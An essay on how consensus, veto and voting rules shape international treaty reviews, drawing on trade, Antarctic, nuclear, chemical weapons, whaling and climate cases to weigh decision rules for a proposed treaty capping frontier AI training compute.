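Giving everyone a veto avoids that insult, but it doesn't make the parties equal. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the political scientist Richard Steinberg, examines how consensus worked in practice in the world trade system. It distinguishes law-based bargaining, in which states respect the formal equality of the procedure, from power-based bargaining, in which strong states use pressure from outside the rules. Law-based bargaining produces deals that benefit all states roughly equally, while power-based bargaining can leave some states worse off than before, even though none of them objected.

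Steinberg found that governments launched rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining but closed them, and settled the binding rules, through power-based bargaining. When the last completed round ended in the 1990s, for example, the United States and the European Community joined the new World Trade Organization and withdrew from the old trade agreement. A developing country could refuse the new package, but the old rules would no longer cover its trade with its two largest customers. Steinberg calls consensus in the trade system "organized hypocrisy". In his account, the powerful members kept the consensus rule partly because they learned from open discussion what weaker members would accept, which helped them set the agenda.

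States could apply similar pressure over an AI agreement. The United States already decides which countries may buy advanced AI chips, and a government waiting for an export licence might hesitate to block an American proposal. Such pressure can keep a minor power from blocking a review, so an advocate of consensus might welcome it. It would do little when the objector is a great power, as in most of the failed weapons reviews.

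### The least willing state sets the limit

*How to Agree Without Agreeing*, a November 2026 paper by Casper van Elteren and Maria Kleshnina of Queensland University of Technology, combines several of these ideas in a model. Each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and the proposal passes if nobody vetoes it.

Four quantities decide what a member does. The first, h, is how much it favours the proposal, and is negative if the member is opposed. Taking a public position in either direction has a cost, Δ. A veto has an extra cost, c, and it also forfeits b, which is what the member gains when the meeting reaches a decision. The immediate gain from a veto, compared with standing aside, is then

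G = −h − Δ − c − b

A veto may also damage future cooperation. If L is how much worse the member's future would be after a veto than after passage, and β is the weight it gives to the next round, the member vetoes when its immediate gain from blocking, G, exceeds the discounted future loss, βL.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina illustrate this with a public-position cost of 0.5, an extra veto cost of 0.25 and a decision value of 0.5. With those values, four members could respond as follows.

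| How much the member favours the proposal (h) | Immediate gain from a veto (G) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2.05 | Supports it openly |
| 0.3 | −1.55 | Stands aside, because speaking up costs more than it is worth |
| −1 | −0.25 | Stands aside despite being opposed, because a veto does not pay |
| −2 | 0.75 | Stands aside if the future loss is at least 0.75, and otherwise vetoes |

Three of the four may stand aside, for quite different reasons, and the minutes would look the same in each case.

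Proposals can also vary in strictness. Van Elteren and Kleshnina measure this on a scale from 0 to 1 and write g for the loss that a member would suffer from a proposal of full strictness. The strictest proposal that an opposed member will let pass is

(b + c + βL) / g

The strictest proposal the whole group can adopt is the lowest of these individual limits, or 1 if they are all higher than 1.

For example, three states might be reviewing a limit on training compute. A strictness of 1 would cut the limit by half, and a strictness of 0.5 would cut it by a quarter.

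| State | Value of a decision (b) | Cost of a veto (c) | Future at stake (βL) | Loss at full strictness (g) | Strictest proposal it will let pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvenia | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Any (1.2) |
| Belmark | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Corland | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The review can cut the compute limit by at most 15%, because that is the most Corland will accept and every other state would accept more. The maximum would still be 15% if a hundred more states like Arvenia joined. A two-thirds vote would allow a cut of 40%, but Corland would then have to decide whether to obey, which is the problem Maggi and Morelli identified.

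The formula also suggests how the other states could get Corland to accept a larger cut. They could reduce its loss, perhaps by sharing the benefits of existing models with it. They could connect the review to something else Corland values, so that a veto would put more at risk. If that raised the future at stake for Corland from 0.1 to 0.3, the largest possible cut would rise from 15% to 25%. They could also make vetoes more embarrassing. The president of the 2026 nuclear review made them less embarrassing by not putting the final text forward.

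The formula assumes that everyone knows everyone else's limit. In a real negotiation, Corland would have good reason to claim its limit was 0.1, and the chair would have to guess the real one. The formula also assumes that a weaker text is always easier to pass. That was not true of the 2026 dispute over naming Iran, which neither a stricter nor a weaker text would have settled. Some parties to an AI agreement might reject a very small cut because it would make a dangerous situation look safe.

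### How the freedom to dilute a text weakens restraint

Flexible drafting makes agreement easier, and negotiators usually value it. But Van Elteren and Kleshnina show that it can also undermine the threat that persuades members to accept strict proposals.

Suppose two states take turns making proposals. With an accepted proposal of strictness x, the proposer gains x and the other state loses x. A state that vetoes a proposal loses 0.5. If the states consider only the present round, the responding state will accept a strictness of up to 0.5, because it would lose more by accepting a stricter proposal than by vetoing it.

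Now suppose the two states have an understanding that each will let the other's strict proposals pass, and that if either breaks it, they will adopt only empty texts from then on. If each state values the next round at 80% of the present one, the responding state will accept a loss of up to 0.5 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.9, because it will be the proposer next time and can expect the other state to let its strict proposal pass.

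If a state breaks the understanding, the next proposer is supposed to offer an empty text as punishment, which would gain the proposer nothing. It could instead gain 0.5 by offering a text of strictness 0.5. The other state would let this pass, because a veto would leave it just as badly off and would not change what follows. The proposer therefore has no reason to carry out the punishment. Both states can work this out beforehand, so the threat does not deter them, and the understanding that depended on it fails. They can still agree, but at 0.5 rather than 0.9.

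Limiting what members may propose can restore the threat. If the only choices are the strict text and the empty one, the proposer cannot offer a compromise. A minimum level of strictness, or a charge for changing the prescribed proposal, can have the same effect under some conditions. An AI review might try this by asking delegates to accept or refuse a recommended compute limit as a whole. The risk is that, if members consider only the present round and the limit is too strict for one of them, the review adopts nothing of substance, even though a compromise would have achieved something.

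Van Elteren and Kleshnina also had pairs of simple learning programs play a related game for two million rounds. When the game was likely to continue and the programs started with no expectations, proposals passed in 95.1% of the final rounds. Yet only 0.3% of the pairs had settled on rules that neither program could gain by breaking in any situation. The rules usually failed this test because of what the programs would do after a dispute, since they had so few disputes to learn from. More than a third of the pairs passed when the programs started with optimistic expectations, so the exact 0.3% figure means little. Diplomats also differ from learning programs. But the result is still a good reason not to treat a long run of agreed documents as proof that an agreement could survive a serious quarrel.

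### The Antarctic record

Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared the theory with the regular meetings of the Antarctic Treaty, where any of the 29 states with decision-making rights can block a measure. Of 1,595 working papers that governments had submitted since 1991, they could classify 366 as proposals either to revise an existing arrangement or to create a new one. States adopted 80% of the proposed revisions (220 of 276) at the same meeting where they were submitted, compared with 38% of the proposals for new arrangements.

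Outright refusal was uncommon, with the records showing no agreement for 7% of the new proposals. Delegates deferred 30% or referred them elsewhere, and accepted another 24% without adopting a formal instrument. A government that wants to stop a proposal can often ask for more study instead of vetoing it.

In 2022, for example, the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee could not recommend special protection for the emperor penguin because China did not support it, although every other member did. China was still opposed in 2025, but that year it co-sponsored a revised plan to protect one penguin colony, which passed and updated the original plan from 2008.

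The gap between 80% and 38% reflects more than novelty. Governments can only revise arrangements that have already passed once, so revisions concern subjects on which agreement is possible. Many revisions also follow reviews scheduled by the treaty system, and new proposals tend to be broader. When van Elteren and Kleshnina compared papers from similar periods, on similar subjects and through similar channels, the gap narrowed from 42 percentage points to 28. It narrowed further with time. Among proposals that they could follow for two more meetings, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals led to an instrument, and under some ways of coding the records the remaining difference could be due to chance. They also noticed the pattern before they measured it, and relied heavily on AI models to code the documents.

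The safest conclusion is that consensus delays new measures more than it delays revisions. Sponsors who persist sometimes succeed. Governments began proposing a marine reserve in the Ross Sea in 2012 and adopted it in 2016, after changes that met first China's concerns and then Russia's. The sponsors of a reserve off East Antarctica also made concessions, cutting it from seven areas to three, but their proposal was still a draft in 2025.

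### Building institutions at the start

Even a delay could be serious for frontier AI. When the parties to the Antarctic Treaty fail to revise a plan for a penguin colony, the old plan normally stays in force and still protects the colony. An old compute limit would be a less effective fallback. A four-year delay, already long for a marine reserve, would matter much more for a rule about AI training.

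The theory gives a reason to create the main institutions in the founding treaty. If the founding talks collapse, states that want an agreement are left with no treaty. Once the treaty exists, a state that is content with it can block an addition and keep everything it already has. In the model, a state that loses little by using its veto sets a low limit on what the others can add. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention ran into this problem when they tried to add inspections two decades after the treaty entered into force. The Antarctic data also support the theory, but more weakly, because many of the papers dealt with particular sites and few proposed anything as ambitious as an inspectorate.

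One objection to putting institutions in the founding text is that each one gives some government another reason not to sign. A framework convention, as Singapore has suggested, would ease that worry by leaving institutions to later protocols. But a later protocol on inspections would be a new measure, and consensus seems to delay new measures most.

Negotiators might reduce the problem by giving the institutions limited powers at first. An inspectorate that could initially only check companies' reports would be easier to accept than one that could enter any data centre. The parties would still have to agree to each extension of its powers, and a determined opponent could block those too. But they would at least be revising a body that already had staff, a budget and a track record, rather than persuading every government to create one.

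## Sorting the decisions a review of an AI agreement must take

A treaty can use different decision rules for different kinds of decision. A state that would never let others outvote it on the size of its training runs might accept a majority decision on how inspectors label chips. The parties to an AI agreement would face at least five kinds of decision. They might change the treaty's voting rules or its purpose, for example by turning a ban into a licensing system. They would have to adjust numerical limits, such as a cap on training compute. They would also have to update technical definitions and inspection methods. They might admit new members. Eventually they would have to decide whether to relax the restrictions or end them.

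These decisions differ in how often they come up and in how serious a mistake would be. Definitions may need frequent revision because engineers can make them obsolete in months, while the treaty's purpose may stand for decades. Inspectors can correct a badly designed form the following week, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it.

The categories also overlap. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations, and a developer uses chips that calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. If the treaty's technical staff count each 8-bit operation as a full operation, the developer may perform 10²⁴ of them. If they count it as half an operation, they double the limit for anyone using those chips, though they would describe the decision as clarifying a definition.

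### The two MIRI drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task). It has proposed two versions of a treaty, which share many articles but divide up the decisions very differently. The earlier version is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The later one is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

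Both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

| Decision | Book draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change the main text, including its purpose and voting rules | Every party must accept; if the council recommends the change, 90 days' silence counts as acceptance | Council consensus |
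| Raise or lower the training limit | Council majority | Council consensus |
| Update definitions and inspection methods | Council majority | Technical body, unless a council member vetoes |
| Exempt an activity from the limit | Two-thirds of the council | Technical body, unless a council member vetoes |
| Add a seat to the council | Same as a change to the main text | Council consensus |
| Make an urgent change | Head of the technical staff, for 30 days | Head of the technical body, for 30 days |

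The executive council in the book draft has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats by right, and the parties elect the other ten. When the technical staff propose a new limit, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and votes if it fails. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change the limit for every party, even if the United States and China both voted against.

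Changing the treaty's main text is much harder. Under *Article XIV* of the book draft, any party may propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support considering it (64 states in a treaty with 190). Every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, a procedure similar to one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A single state can still block the change, but it must object openly and on time, because failing to reply doesn't count as a rejection.

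The notes to the book draft justify this high bar as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. But the bar doesn't apply to the thresholds, which a council majority can change. The exemption rule has a similar gap. If all 15 members vote, exempting a medical project from the limit takes ten votes, while raising the limit for everyone takes eight. Eight or nine members who failed to win the exemption could therefore raise the limit instead.

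A majority could even raise the limit so far that the ban no longer stopped anyone. Opponents would argue that this changed the treaty's purpose and therefore needed an amendment. But under the draft, the council itself rules on disputes about the treaty, so it would judge the extent of its own powers.

Scher and colleagues close these gaps by giving each council member a veto. Their council starts with only two members, the United States and China. Neither could raise the limit without the other's agreement, even if a new American president had promised to free AI companies from restrictions. They argue that the consensus rule makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve a change.

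The other parties would have no vote. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore their suggestions, and its own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed. A country that joined because it was content with a limit of 10²⁴ might later have to enforce a limit of 10²³, or accept the United States and China training up to 10²⁵.

MIRI wants as many countries as possible to join, so any dispute over membership would be about who sits on the council. Scher and colleagues leave that to negotiation. Each additional council member would bring another veto, which can only narrow the range of changes that pass.

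Both drafts schedule a review conference every three years, but neither review clause requires the conference to decide anything specific. The council would make updates between conferences, so a failed review like those of the nuclear treaty would do little harm. However, a disagreement between the two members of the council that Scher and colleagues propose could block every update.

### Giving the threshold to safety institutes

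Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would let these institutes set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. They call their proposal a conditional treaty. A developer could train a model above the threshold but would have to let the institutes examine it and accept audits of the developer's own security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

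This would lower the stakes of changing the number. A cut from 10²⁴ to 10²³ would make many training runs illegal under MIRI's drafts, whereas under a conditional treaty it would put more developers under inspection without automatically stopping any of them. The parties also would not need to make a major decision to relax the treaty, since a developer could go ahead whenever the institutes judged the risk acceptable.

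The argument would move to individual models. Scholefield and colleagues do not recommend a voting rule for the institutes, which is a large gap in the proposal. If the British institute wanted a pause and its American counterpart did not, the treaty would need a way to settle the disagreement. Test results might not be enough, because the British institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

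Access is another difficulty, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. China might therefore have to rely on an American institute's verdict on an American model. China also had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

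MIRI's notes on the book draft describe a mutual distrust that would affect any such arrangement. Political leaders may not want to give technical experts so much power, and the experts may doubt that diplomats can settle technical questions fast enough. As a possible compromise, the notes suggest sorting definitions by how much they matter and how soon technology might make them outdated.

Sorting decisions by this test makes most of a review easier. Technical staff could decide how to register a new type of chip, which matters little and changes often. All the parties should have a say in the definition of superintelligence, which matters a great deal and should rarely change. But the test doesn't settle the hardest question, which is who should set the training limit. The limit matters a great deal, which is a reason to involve all the parties, but it also goes out of date quickly, which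 is a reason to leave it to technical staff.

### A general treaty with separate protocols

Some scholars would divide the decisions among several treaties. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas consider a framework convention on AI, with separate protocols to spell out the details later. A protocol is a treaty in its own right, so it can have its own members and rules. States might let a majority update a protocol on incident reports but require consensus to update one on training compute.

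Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it lists nine possible protocols under three aims: sharing AI's benefits, addressing global risks, and making decisions about advanced AI that people everywhere regard as legitimate. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. That gives the parties a condition for relaxing the ban, though someone would still have to decide when developers had met it.

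Protocols make it easier for states to give up the veto over adopting a text. A state that is bound only by the protocols it ratifies loses little when a two-thirds majority adopts one it dislikes. The parties to the convention on conventional weapons cannot adopt protocols by majority, since they need consensus even to start negotiating.

The states that matter most could use the same freedom to stay out of the most important protocol. The United States might join the framework and a protocol on incident reports, but refuse any limit on training. Villalobos and Maas recognise that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that has a broad scope but sets specific duties from the start where governments already agree. To keep negotiations on the rest from stalling, the convention would list the likely protocols, set a timetable for negotiating each, and create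 the body that would oversee them.

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed on little more than talks and an incident channel, so a hybrid drafted then might have contained firm duties on incident reporting but only a timetable for compute limits. It would have given the two governments an institution and some practice in working together. But either could still have kept a compute protocol from having much effect by not joining it.

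### Why a frozen limit gets looser

A consensus rule requires the same agreement to raise a limit as to lower it, but in practice it favours looser limits because an unchanged cap weakens over time.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years after the treaty began, a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk. To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, the first three-yearly review would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² operations.

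Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress, according to the same research.

To address this, Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, and they would ban research into more efficient training. If the research ban worked perfectly, a frozen limit would remain almost as effective and the veto would do little harm. But a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to detect than a large data centre, and Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may continue despite the ban.

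Their emergency power helps a little. The head of the technical body can change the limit at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore end an emergency cut by withholding approval, whereas in the book draft a council majority could keep the cut in place. A month might be long enough to interrupt a suspicious training run, though not to correct a limit that had become too loose.

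### An easier rule for tightening

The obvious remedy is to make the limit easier to lower than to raise. The table below applies this to a hypothetical council of 15 members.

| Situation | Consensus for any change | Two-thirds for any change | Two-thirds to tighten, consensus to relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training becomes more efficient; 12 members want a lower limit and 3 object | Limit stays and weakens | Limit falls | Limit falls |
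| Companies lobby for a higher limit; 12 members agree and 3 object | Limit stays | Limit rises | Limit stays |
| A recent cut proves needlessly strict; 14 members want to reverse it and 1 objects | Cut stays | Council reverses the cut | Cut stays |

The split rule does better than either of the others in the first two situations taken together, if the danger is real. It fails in the third, where one state can stop the others from correcting a mistake. A cautious government might also vote against a reasonable cut for fear of never being able to undo it. A state that had fallen behind might support a severe cut to freeze its rivals, and then refuse to lift it.

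The parties could reduce this problem by letting two-thirds of the council reverse a cut within a year. After that, restoring the old limit would again need consensus. The one-year deadline matters because the same number of operations produces more capability each year, so an old limit restored after five years would allow more capable systems than it did before.

They would also need to define "relaxing", or states could evade the split rule. In the 8-bit example, a majority could have doubled the limit by changing how staff counted operations. A strict definition would treat a change as a relaxation if it allowed any training run that the treaty had banned. This would cover the change in counting, but also some sensible reforms. Suppose scientists developed a reliable test of dangerous capabilities and the parties wanted to use it instead of the compute limit. The new rule would be stricter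 for some models and more lenient for others, so it would need consensus. The council could instead add the test by a two-thirds vote and keep the compute limit until everyone agreed to drop it. Developers would have to satisfy both rules in the meantime.

Some opponents of the split rule doubt that tightening a limit is always safer. A needlessly low limit could delay useful medicines or better defences against cyberattacks. MIRI itself warns that overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions for little or no benefit, and gives this as one reason to have a careful revision process.

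### Would states join on those terms?

Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Under the split rule, the United States and China would have to accept future cuts that they might vote against. Most of the other council members would have no company training near the limit, so they would lose little by voting for a cut.

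Both MIRI drafts require a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A government that lost a vote on the limit could therefore not keep those clusters by leaving. A country that cannot be outvoted can accept these terms more easily, which may be why strict exit rules fit better with the veto that Scher and colleagues give the United States and China.

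The obstacle is smaller if governments are already very alarmed. A government willing to ban training runs of a size that companies have already carried out has given up a great deal, and lowering the limit further to keep the ban effective might seem minor. MIRI wrote the book draft, which uses majority votes, for a world in which many governments recognise a shared danger. But even an alarmed government that trusts its own judgement about the current limit might have less trust in other governments' judgement about later ones.

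A cap on the size of each cut would partly address this concern. If tests showed that training had become twice as efficient in a year, two-thirds of the council could halve the limit but go no further without consensus. The cut would only restore the strictness that every party had accepted when it joined. Governments would then argue about how to measure efficiency instead. Both MIRI drafts require developers to disclose their code for monitored runs, which would give the technical staff some evidence. The staff would know less about methods that companies or armies were hiding.

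The parties could also let only the United States and China block a cut to the limit. No other country could then stop the limit from keeping pace with technology, and neither leading power could be forced to accept a cut. This would be easier to negotiate, but it would not help if either of them objected. As with new institutions, it may be easier to settle such cuts in the founding treaty than at a later review.

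## Choosing the decision rule, and establishing that consensus exists

Before a government gives up its veto, it will want to know how many allies it would need to stop a change it dislikes. On a council of 15, it needs none if decisions require consensus, and five if ten votes are enough to pass a change. Treaties already use both kinds of rule, along with some in between.

### Strict consensus

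The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiate arms treaties, cannot vote when its members disagree. The UN General Assembly gave it a mandate to work by consensus, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, although the Assembly's own disarmament committee may vote. The conference has not negotiated a treaty since its talks on a nuclear test ban ended in 1996. Its members also need consensus to adopt a programme of work, and in most years they have not agreed on one.

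Under strict consensus, a state can disagree with a decision without blocking it. In 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention reappointed the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. One state voiced opposition but did not formally object, so the decision passed by consensus, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, a report on that meeting. An AI review could settle many small matters this way. But strict consensus fails when a state cares enough about the result to accept the blame for blocking it.

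### Consensus without the accused state

In January 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, made an exception to its consensus rule. If a state committed "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments, the others could act without its consent. Diplomats call this "consensus minus one". The others were limited to declarations and political steps outside the offending state's territory.

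They used the exception in July 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia from their meetings over the war in Bosnia. Yugoslavia then refused to extend the stay of the organisation's monitors in Kosovo and two other regions, and they left in 1993. By suspending Yugoslavia, the other states showed their disapproval but lost their observers in Kosovo, where another war broke out five years later.

A state with one loyal friend can defeat the exception. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Belarus could have objected on its behalf.

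The exception would also have limited use in an AI agreement, because it only makes sense for decisions about a single party, and a decision such as lowering the training limit concerns every party. On a council of only the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose, removing the accused state would leave its accuser to decide alone.

### Consensus first, then a vote

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must try for consensus at their annual conference, but one state cannot stop them for long. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the steps for a matter of substance:

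1. The chair looks for a text to which nobody objects.
2. If there is none when the matter comes up for decision, the chair puts off any vote for 24 hours, uses the time to seek agreement, and reports back before it runs out.
3. If delegates still disagree, two-thirds of the members present and voting can take the decision, unless the convention has a different rule for that subject.

The delay gives opponents a day to trade their objection for a concession, knowing the objection will soon be worth much less. Negotiators argued for a long time over this rule. While they were still drafting it, IAI, an Italian research institute, warned that it might complicate the convention's work.

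The conference usually reaches consensus, but it has held some bitter votes. In April 2002 the United States wanted to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, who refused to resign. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, about a third of the convention's members could remove the head of its inspectorate. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

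In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons, over the opposition of Russia and others. CBW Events, which follows the convention's meetings, reports that the dispute carried over to the next regular session, where members could not reach consensus on a budget that included money for this work and had to vote on that as well. But the work went ahead, and Russia stayed in the convention.

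The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences have a similar rule, although they never use it for their outcome documents. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the draft rules of procedure for the latest conference. Under Rule 28, delegates should make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail and a matter of substance comes up for a vote, the president defers the vote for 48 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. That majority must also include more than half of the states taking part. Bustani would have kept his post under this rule, since only 48 of the 98 delegations that voted or abstained supported his removal.

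Under the written rules, then, neither Russia in 2022 nor the United States and Iran in 2026 could have blocked an outcome document without support from many other states. Yet *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes each state as effectively having a veto. Timing is part of the reason, since the near-final text of 2026 came too late for a 48-hour deferral before the scheduled close.

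Politics matters more than the voting rules. The states without nuclear weapons could outvote the five nuclear powers at any NPT review, but an outcome document is valuable mainly because the nuclear powers have accepted it. If they lost a vote on disarmament, they could disown the result. *The False Binary* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, nonetheless rejects the idea that a review must either reach consensus or fail, and discusses how parties could prepare for other outcomes.

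The two treaties also differ slightly in how they classify questions as procedural or substantive, which could matter for AI. At an NPT conference, the president decides whether a question is procedural, and so can be settled by a simple majority, or substantive. That ruling stands unless a simple majority overturns it. Under the chemical convention, delegates treat a doubtful question as substantive unless they decide otherwise by the majority required for substantive questions. An AI treaty would do better to copy the chemical convention's rule. Otherwise, a friendly chair and a bare majority could double the training limit by calling a change in how staff count 8-bit operations "procedural".

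### How the nuclear treaty became permanent

Article X of the NPT required the parties to meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide, by a majority of all parties, whether it would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They met in New York in 1995, when the treaty had 178 parties, so a decision needed 90 votes.

The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Rules of Procedure* (1995) required the conference to reach a decision before it closed. States had until the evening of 5 May to submit proposals. If they had not agreed by 8 May, the president would defer the vote for 48 hours, and on 10 May they would start voting on all the proposals at once by written ballot. If no proposal won a majority, the one with the fewest votes would be dropped and states would vote again, until one did.

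Canada's proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely had more than 100 co-sponsors, so it was clear before any vote that it would pass. The president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, negotiated an accompanying package that included principles on disarmament, a stronger review process, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. On 11 May the conference adopted the extension without a vote. The decision records that a majority of parties supported extension, so states that disliked it could let it pass without claiming to agree. Several of them put their misgivings on record afterwards.

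The possibility of a vote was not enough to produce agreement. The same delegates, in the same weeks, failed to agree on a review of how the treaty was working, even though the rules allowed a two-thirds vote on that too. For the extension, a vote was scheduled, the conference could not end without a result, and one side already had enough votes to win, so opponents could not have gained anything by holding out.

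But the nuclear powers already had a majority and could have won the vote without the package of concessions. They wanted more than a narrow victory, because a treaty that depends on inspections and restraint needs willing members, so they made concessions and lobbied hard for months. Opponents probably stopped trying to block the extension because of the forced vote, and they kept quiet because of the concessions.

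The extension also required less of governments than lowering a training limit would. It kept existing duties in force and did not require anyone to close a facility.

A review of an AI agreement could still use the ballot to choose a number. Suppose 15 council members need eight votes to set the limit. In the first round, six want no change, five want to halve the limit and four want to cut it to a tenth. The deepest cut has the fewest votes, so it drops out. Its four supporters switch to halving, which wins by nine to six. But the method can go wrong. If halving instead gets four votes and the deeper cut five, halving drops out first, even though nine members prefer it to no change and ten prefer it to the deeper cut. The 1995 rules partly remedied this by letting a majority of the parties admit a new proposal between rounds.

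### Going straight to a vote

The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits with three-quarters of the votes cast, without first exhausting efforts to reach consensus. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling. The seven opponents could have blocked this decision under a consensus rule. Catches fell steeply once the ban took effect.

The countries most determined to keep whaling found ways around the ban. The whaling treaty lets a member exempt itself from a new limit by objecting in time, and Norway objected to the ban and still hunts whales. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the ban. Japan accepted the ban under American pressure but kept hunting through an exemption for research. In 2018 it lost a vote on bringing back commercial whaling and left the commission the following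 year.

The vote helped whales a great deal despite these departures, because most countries had little interest in whaling. A training limit might work less well, because one defector with enough chips could develop the system that the others had agreed not to build.

### When the chair declares consensus

The chair has to judge whether a protest amounts to a formal objection. The NPT's rules empower the president to "ascertain consensus", and they let a majority of those voting overturn a president's ruling. If declaring consensus counts as such a ruling, a president with majority support could declare it while a state was still protesting.

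Chairs of the UN climate talks have done something similar, helped by a gap in the talks' rules. At the first climate conference, in Berlin in 1995, governments could not agree on Rule 42, which covers voting. They have applied the rest of the draft rules ever since and decided almost everything by consensus, as *Efter Cop31*, from the Swedish environmental magazine *Miljö & Utveckling*, explains. They have also never agreed on exactly what consensus requires.

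At Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to a package that included a new climate fund, because it considered the promised emission cuts far too weak. No other state joined it. The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not give one country a veto. She noted Bolivia's position and declared the package adopted. Bolivia called this unlawful, but other governments treated the decisions as valid, and the fund still operates. A year earlier, in Copenhagen, objections from a handful of states, including Bolivia, had stopped the conference from adopting its main accord.

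At Doha in 2012, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine opposed new restrictions on their surplus emission allowances. The Qatari president of the conference, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah, read through the decisions quickly and declared them adopted while Russia's delegate was trying to get his attention. The three states retaliated in June 2013 by holding up the agenda of one of the convention's two permanent negotiating bodies for an entire two-week session. They wanted to discuss how the convention takes decisions, and the subject went onto the agenda of the annual conference. It was still there in November 2026, when delegates at Antalya, Turkey, failed to finish discussing it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) reported in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that it would roll over to the next year.

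The Antalya conference, COP31, ended without its main agreement. Its Turkish president, Murat Kurum, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, who led the negotiations, had proposed two decisions, together called the Antalya Pact. The last draft acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not explicitly mention fossil fuels. After almost 50 hours of overtime, the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also lists Britain. Kurum told the delegates, "It seems that there are parties that object to this text" (Xinhua, *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact*, 2026), and ruled that they had not adopted the decisions.

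Kurum could hardly have followed Espinosa's example, because she overruled one fairly poor country, while he would have had to overrule the EU's 27 members and several of the states most exposed to rising seas. In practice, climate chairs seem to apply an unofficial majority rule in which objections from powerful states count for more.

The conference did adopt separate decisions on subjects such as adaptation. Climate negotiators, unlike the NPT's parties, divide their business into many items, so a dispute over one need not block agreement on the others. An AI review should divide its business in the same way.

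### Who would have won a vote at Antalya?

The collapse revived calls for voting. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026), a campaigner's account of the talks, reports that Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, had complained days earlier about a "small group of states" blocking progress. Panama had written to the presidency demanding decisions by simple majority when consensus failed. Both countries then used the consensus rule to block the pact.

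They might have lost a vote. Many developing countries were ready to accept the text despite its flaws, according to Chatterjee and Kung, who write for an advocacy group, the Third World Network, and blame the EU for the collapse. The European Commission claimed that more than 130 countries wanted to reaffirm earlier commitments, including the move away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support a roadmap for that move. Since the convention has fewer than 200 parties, these figures can both be right only if many governments supported the goal but not the roadmap. Because no vote was held, nobody knows whether one would have produced a stronger text, the weak text that Panama and Vanuatu rejected, or neither.

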